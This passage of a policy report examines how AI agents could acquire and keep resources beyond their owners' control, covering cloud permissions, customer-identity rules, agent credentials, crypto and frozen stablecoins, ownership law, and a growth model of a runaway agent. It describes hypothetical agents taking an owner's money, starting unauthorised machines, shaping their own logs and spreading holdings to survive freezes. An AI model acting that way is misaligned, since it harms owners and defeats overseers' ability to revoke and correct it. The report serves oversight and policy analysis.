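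Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* likewise lists permission to create a resource separately from permission to attach an identity to it. But some Google services used to let people attach an identity without the second permission, and Google Cloud says this still works in some organisations that relied on it. The default identity for its virtual machines also automatically receives a role called Editor, which Google describes as "highly permissive" and advises against in production. An agent that accepts the default could therefore get a machine with broad permissions without planning to.

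All this makes it harder to withdraw an agent's access. A machine that keeps running after the agent's key stops working also keeps its own identity and the access that comes with it. The company has to find and remove the machines, keys and identities the agent created, as well as the key it started with. This would be easier if the approval request had shown the machine's permissions next to its price, and if the company had limited how many machines and keys the agent could create as well as how much it could spend.

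### Rules on who can rent a computer

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and the US government has considered a similar requirement for cloud providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule published that January, would have made US cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities. It followed a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rent American servers to launch attacks.

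The AGORA database of AI laws and policies includes the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which would require cloud providers to collect a foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, including any crypto wallet address. Providers would also record the IP addresses the customer used to access the account. They would have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents or other methods, and decide in advance what to do when they couldn't. The rule would cover free trials, so an agent couldn't avoid the check just by signing up for one.

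The proposal would do little about the extra machine. It exempts accounts that belong to US persons, including anyone located in the United States, so it would not cover an American company's account. The provider would check a foreign company before it opened an account, but not again when the company gave an agent access. The proposal would matter more if an agent tried to open its own account, because the provider would at least have to ask who the customer was and where. If the agent claimed to be American, the provider would have to take reasonable care to verify that.

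*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the proposal's aim but argued that the rule would be ineffective, make American providers less competitive and create new privacy risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wanted the government to go ahead with customer identification but delay the rest of the proposal, including a requirement that providers report when foreign customers trained large AI models.

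Nearly three years later, the proposal appears to have stalled. AGORA lists it as not enacted, and the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 leaves it out. American cloud providers don't yet have to run these checks, though the omission doesn't mean the department has withdrawn the proposal.

The government has instead focused on advanced chips and China. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips in someone else's data centre. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre abroad will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that if a data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customers, the bureau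 will presume that the supplier knew of a violation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the bureau expects foreign data centres to check whether their customers are from the restricted countries.

This is a kind of customer-identification rule, but its threshold is 12 million on the government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An agent renting one machine is far below that. The checks also concern where a customer is based and who owns it, and a company in Ohio would give the same answers whether a person or an agent ran its account. The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access, and Congress has not passed the bill.

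### Identity for the agent itself

If checks on customers don't reveal an agent, the agent could carry its own identification. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists what an organisation doesn't know when a customer's agent contacts it: who the customer is, whether they authorised the agent, how far that authority extends, and whether this is the same agent they set up. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, points out that financial rules assume a human holds the account.

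Different kinds of identification answer different questions.

| Kind of identification | What it can prove | What remains unknown about the extra machine |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That several requests came under the same name, if the name is hard to copy | Whether the company wanted the machine |
| Signed web request | That whoever holds a particular secret key sent the request, and that nobody altered the signed parts | Why the agent sent it |
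| Registry entry | Which person or firm answers for the agent | Whether that firm knows about the machine |
| Proof of software | Which model and tools the agent is running | What the model will choose to do |
| Mandate | What the company authorised | Nothing, if it says "one machine"; a great deal, if it says "whatever the tests need" |

Any program can claim an identifier, but a signature makes the claim harder to fake. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a standard for such signatures in 2024. The agent, or the company that runs it, signs each request to a website with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. This lets the website distinguish a real shopping assistant from an impostor using its name. But the signature shows only that the request came from whoever holds the assistant's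 key, and the assistant may have millions of users with different instructions.

A registry connects the key to someone accountable. Arbel and colleagues describe a general requirement that agents present credentials, and a milder version that would apply only in high-risk areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. Under the milder version, lawmakers would have to decide whether to cover the rental of ordinary servers. If they didn't, the rule would not apply to the purchase an agent most needs to make when trying to copy itself.

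Developers could instead train models to identify themselves voluntarily. Arbel and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because some developers can't be trusted to do it and users may be able to remove the training. Honest agents would identify themselves, but a website would learn little when a visitor didn't, since that visitor might be an ordinary person.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) deals with what a company that relies on a cloud agent needs to verify: which model the agent uses, whether anyone has added an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour), which tools it calls and which other agents take part. These checks would reveal that somebody had secretly swapped the model, but they wouldn't reveal hidden aims in a model the company chose itself, because they would correctly show the expected model.

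The agent that started the extra machine could still use its registered name, sign its requests, belong to a known company and run the approved model. Identification is meant to establish who is acting, so it can't show whether an agent is acting for its principal. Comparing each request with what the customer authorised comes closer to showing this. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that organisations make this comparison, and refuse a request that goes further or refer it to the customer. The request for the extra machine would fail that check if the company had authorised only one machine.

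Identification is more useful once somebody has noticed a problem. The company would have a record of what the agent did in its name. It could also withdraw the agent's authority, and every organisation that checked the credential would then turn the agent away without the company having to contact each one. This works only with organisations that check, though *Law at the Speed of AI* expects that each one that starts checking will put pressure on those it deals with to register their agents.

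### Computing power for crypto

An agent could also pay for computing power from its own crypto wallet instead of the company's account. Besides the cloud companies that accept crypto, Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' language models.

Paying in crypto removes the bank's check on the customer, but other checks may remain. The seller can still ask for identification when someone opens an account, though US law does not yet set a general minimum for what sellers must ask for. The seller can also monitor its machines for abuse. If somebody bought the crypto with dollars at a regulated exchange, the exchange has identified that person. In the European Union, companies that host crypto wallets for agents would need a licence, according to *SoK*.

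A stablecoin's issuer would often know nothing about the agent, because the proposed US rules cover only customers who deal with the issuer directly. The National Law Review's *FinCEN and Banking Agencies Propose Customer Identification Program Rule for Stablecoin Issuers* reports that regulators considered it nearly impossible to check every holder's identity. An agent could earn stablecoins from a client and spend them on a server without dealing with the issuer, so the server's seller might be the only firm able to ask who was paying.

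## Whether gains would last and grow to a dangerous size

An owner who finds a strange charge on her statement will probably revoke her agent's access, but by then the agent could have turned the money into something she can't reach.

### What survives revocation

Suppose the woman with the electricity bill discovers that her agent has taken $1,000 from her over several months. She changes her password, cancels her card and disconnects the agent. The table shows what the agent might have by then.

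| What the agent has | Who has legal title | Who can stop the agent using it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money still in her bank account | She does | She or the bank | At once, except for payments already sent |
| A balance at a payment firm | The customer named on the account | That customer or the firm | At once, if the firm knows which balance it is |
| Stablecoins in a self-custodial wallet | Probably she does, since her money paid for them | The issuer, by freezing the tokens | Quickly once the issuer decides to, but someone must first find the address and make a case |
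| A prepaid server | The provider owns the machine, and the account holder has the right to use it | The account holder or the provider | At once if either acts, otherwise when the paid time runs out |
| A new account in her name | Probably she does, although she may not know about it | She or the firm that runs it | At once, after she finds it |
| A person it has hired | Nobody owns a person's help, but she may appear to be the employer | She or the person | As soon as she reaches them, though finished work stays finished |

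Most of these depend on somebody knowing what the agent has bought or hired. She would find a server the agent charged to her card, but not one it paid for in stablecoins. A freelancer the agent hired from her email account would have no reason to stop until she wrote to them, and she might not know to write until the bill arrived.

The wallet is the hardest case, because even if she won the tokens in court, only someone with the secret key could send them. That leaves the issuer, and issuers do freeze tokens. FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026) reports that in April Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, froze $344 million at two addresses after the US government shared information with it. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, says that Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses in 12 months and froze more than $2.24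 billion. Tether has taken only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses off the list, and in 2025 it destroyed more than half of all frozen tokens.

That is an average of about $460,000 per address. A few very large freezes probably pull the average up, so Tether may freeze many small balances too, though few investigators would spend a day tracing $1,000. Some crypto, such as bitcoin, has no issuer that could freeze it.

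An agent's host can still shut it down even if the agent has plenty of money. To keep running after its owner revokes its permissions, the agent needs a running machine, access to a language model and money the owner can't reach, all at the same time. If the owner cancels the card that paid for the model, a copy of the agent on a prepaid server still has a working computer but may have no model to use.

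### Who owns what an agent gains

Qu and colleagues note that legal systems don't currently recognise AI software as a legal actor. An agent therefore can't own the tokens, even if it alone has the key. The tokens belong to some person or company, and which one is a legal question.

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers a case where a company called Parent, Inc. tells an AI system to make a profit from patents. The system keeps some inventions to itself and sets up a second business, Orphan, Inc., which uses them to sell medical software. Fagan would give Orphan to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which a newborn calf belongs to the cow's owner. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested instead that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without being asked. Fagan thinks this would encourage people to disown their agents to avoid tax.

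If nobody can trace an agent to an owner, Fagan would usually let whoever takes it first keep it. For an agent on a rented cloud server, that means the first party to get decrypted access and take custody. Governments or charities could offer a bounty where the agent wasn't worth the trouble of capturing. These rewards would give strangers a reason to hunt for runaway agents, which few people have now. But a finder who wanted the agent's income might keep it running.

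Bayern (2019) argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that US law already allows a company with no people in it. A founder sets up a limited liability company and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software decides. The founder then leaves. The company has no owners, but it can still own property and make contracts.

Matthew Scherer objects that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue after its only member had gone, partly because some statutes define an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons. Bayern replies that definitions don't override a statute's working rules, and that several states expressly provide for LLCs without members. Under a model law that many states draw on, an LLC without members dissolves after 90 days by default, but Fagan thinks the founder might be able to remove this limit. No court seems to have settled the question for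 a company run by software. Only one state would have to accept Bayern's view, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

If Bayern is right, a founder who later changed their mind would have no say over the company's money. Regulators could still act against the company, the state could seek to dissolve it, and it would lose lawsuits by default if it failed to hire a lawyer. But somebody would have to know that an algorithm was running it. LoPucki's 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities* warns that a legal identity would let algorithms conceal what they are while they trade and accumulate wealth.

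Delaware is considering a draft bill from June, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), for a company that an AI agent would manage but that could not outlive its human or corporate owner. The company would need exactly one member, its owner, and would dissolve if it had none. Anything left after it paid its debts would go to the member. The member would have to be technically able to shut the agent down, and a state official could order the company dissolved immediately on reasonable grounds, such as activity outside its stated purpose. The member could itself be a Delaware LLC, so the arrangement would still rely on the state checking who is behind that LLC.

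The bill's backers argued in Fortune (2026) that a legal form would make an agent's conduct traceable and give courts a defined party to hold liable for damages. Critics worry more about who pays for harm than about who keeps the profits. Rep. James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, fears the plan could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. In WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia said there was no overarching plan for dealing with the fallout.

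Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) raises a problem with a bill that the legislature returns to in January 2027. The state would rely on the agent's own activity log, and an agent might be able to influence that evidence and so hide its gains. Bank statements and suppliers' invoices would be a useful check on the log, because the agent doesn't write them.

Other states are going the opposite way. A Missouri bill would stop AI from owning property or managing a company and would make its owner or user responsible for any harm it causes, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists Idaho and Utah among the states that have passed or considered similar laws. These laws would make it clearer who owns an asset,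 but they wouldn't recover tokens from a wallet whose key only the agent has.

### Growth against the risk of a freeze

Whatever survives could also grow. Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and reinvests everything it makes. The time it needs to reach $10 million is:

months = ln(10,000,000 ÷ 1,000) ÷ ln(1 + monthly growth)

This comes to about 50 months at 20% growth a month and about 13 months at 100%. Now suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that everything the agent has is frozen:

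chance of reaching $10 million = 0.9^months

The agent has about a 0.5% chance in the first case and a 25% chance in the second. At 5% a month, still a very good return by most investors' standards, it would need nearly 16 years and have about a two-in-a-billion chance.

The growth rates are the least certain part of this model. Money that grows 20% a month multiplies ninefold in a year, and money that doubles every month multiplies about 4,000-fold. The agents that ran real shops mostly struggled to make any profit. An agent might double $1,000 in a month by doing a few jobs well, but to double $5 million it would need to do thousands of times as much work. Growth would probably slow as the agent got richer, and larger sums would attract more attention. An agent that learned from its mistakes might lower the risk of a freeze, but it would have to learn a great deal to make up for the slower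 growth and the added attention.

The odds look different if many agents try. Suppose each starts with $1,000 and has the same chance, *p*, of reaching $10 million. If freezes hit them independently, the chance that at least one of *N* agents gets there is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Separate holdings of $1,000 | At 20% growth a month | At 100% growth a month |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5% | 25% |
| Ten, with independent risks | 5% | 94% |
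| 100, with independent risks | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 100, all frozen together if any is | 0.5% | 25% |

The last row is the extreme case of a shared weakness, in which having 100 agents is no better than having one. This could happen if a single model supplier learns to recognise all 100.

One agent could also divide its money among many holdings and respread what remained after each loss. Freezes would then take roughly a tenth of its money each month instead of occasionally taking all of it. Average monthly growth would fall from 20% to 8% in the slower case (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08) and from 100% to 80% in the faster one. The agent would need about ten years or 16 months, respectively, to reach $10 million, but it would be likely to get there if the risks to its holdings really were independent.

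Even a small risk shared by all the accounts undoes much of this. If there is also a 2% chance each month of losing everything at once, the agent has about a 9% chance of lasting the ten years, and the fast-growing agent has about a 73% chance of lasting the 16 months. Institutions would therefore gain more from linking related accounts and freezing them together than from catching the same accounts one at a time. But freezing them together would usually come too late to stop the fast-growing agent unless the monthly risk were much higher than 2%.

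### What the money would buy

One way to judge these sums is by how many hours of running an agent they would pay for, at Qu and colleagues' figure of a dollar an hour. Another is by how many advanced AI chips they would rent. Rents vary with the chip and the contract, so the table uses an illustrative $3 per chip per hour.

| Sum | Agents it would run for a year | Chips it would rent for a year |
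|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | One, for about six weeks | One, for about two weeks |
| $100,000 | 11 | 4 |
| $10 million | 1,140 | 380 |
| $1 billion | 114,000 | 38,000 |

An agent with $10 million could not come close to training a leading model of its own. Leading developers spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and one that spent $10 billion would get through the agent's $10 million in about nine hours. If the 380 chips were Nvidia H100s, they would be only half the number at which the new US rule on remote access starts to apply.

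Some people are convinced that a runaway agent's gains would not last or grow to a dangerous size. The agent would face banks, governments and AI developers that have vastly more money and, in many cases, better models. It would also have to spend much of what it earned on keeping itself running, while fighting it could be a minor expense for its opponents.

Others object to the comparison because the agent doesn't have to outspend anyone. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent only needs to be profitable in some narrow line of work, or occasionally. They estimate that $1,000 would keep one running for six weeks while it looked for its next job. A modest sum could also pay people to do what the agent can't. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent seeking steady revenue might drift into crime because it pays better, and hire people to help.

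An agent that survives without gaining more resources is mostly a nuisance today. But it could become more capable without becoming richer, because an agent that rents its language model can switch to a better one whenever a company releases one. The danger from an agent with few resources therefore depends heavily on how long it can keep them. The people trying to find the agent would get better models too, so it isn't clear which side would benefit more as time passes.

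### Power that people hand over willingly

Agents may gain influence over far more money without stealing any. If Muse's first two and a half million shoppers each made one purchase at the average of $200, Muse helped with $500 million of spending, 50 times the runaway agent's target. For many of those purchases, Muse probably just found what the user had already decided to buy. But if users increasingly let it choose, that spending would become a form of influence.

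*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government even if no AI system sought power. It says these societal systems serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems need human work to run. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI replaces most workers, money no longer goes mainly to people, who then have less to spend and less leverage.

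They expect competition to drive the change. A company that required human approval for every investment or choice of supplier would lose business to one that let AI decide faster. Firms would also stop training people for jobs they expected to automate, leaving fewer people able to take the work back. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies could use their growing wealth to shape the rules. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but contribute less and less to the economy. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food.

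A runaway agent controls money that legally belongs to someone else, so people could keep legal title to everything and still lose control of it. Any owner could revoke an agent's access at any time, but a business whose agents handled all its purchasing might no longer have anyone who knew how to do the purchasing.

The argument depends on a long chain of predictions, any of which could fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Labour's share of income held steady through electrification and the arrival of computers, which is also a difficulty for Kulveit and colleagues. They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. A long fall in labour's share would support their view, particularly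 if consumer spending fell with it.

It is also unclear who would gain the power that people gave up. If millions of owners use the same agent, the company that runs it could redirect much of their spending by changing which shops the agent buys from. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power could concentrate in a few people's hands, but they think much of it could pass to AI systems whose work would be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee closely.

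People willingly delegating to agents could plausibly shift much more power than any one runaway agent, since more money is involved and nobody is trying to stop it. The shift would also be slower and more visible, which leaves time to respond, although Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for how. Spending limits, mandates and freezes wouldn't help, because the owner would have allowed every payment. These controls might even encourage people to hand over more by making agents safer to use.
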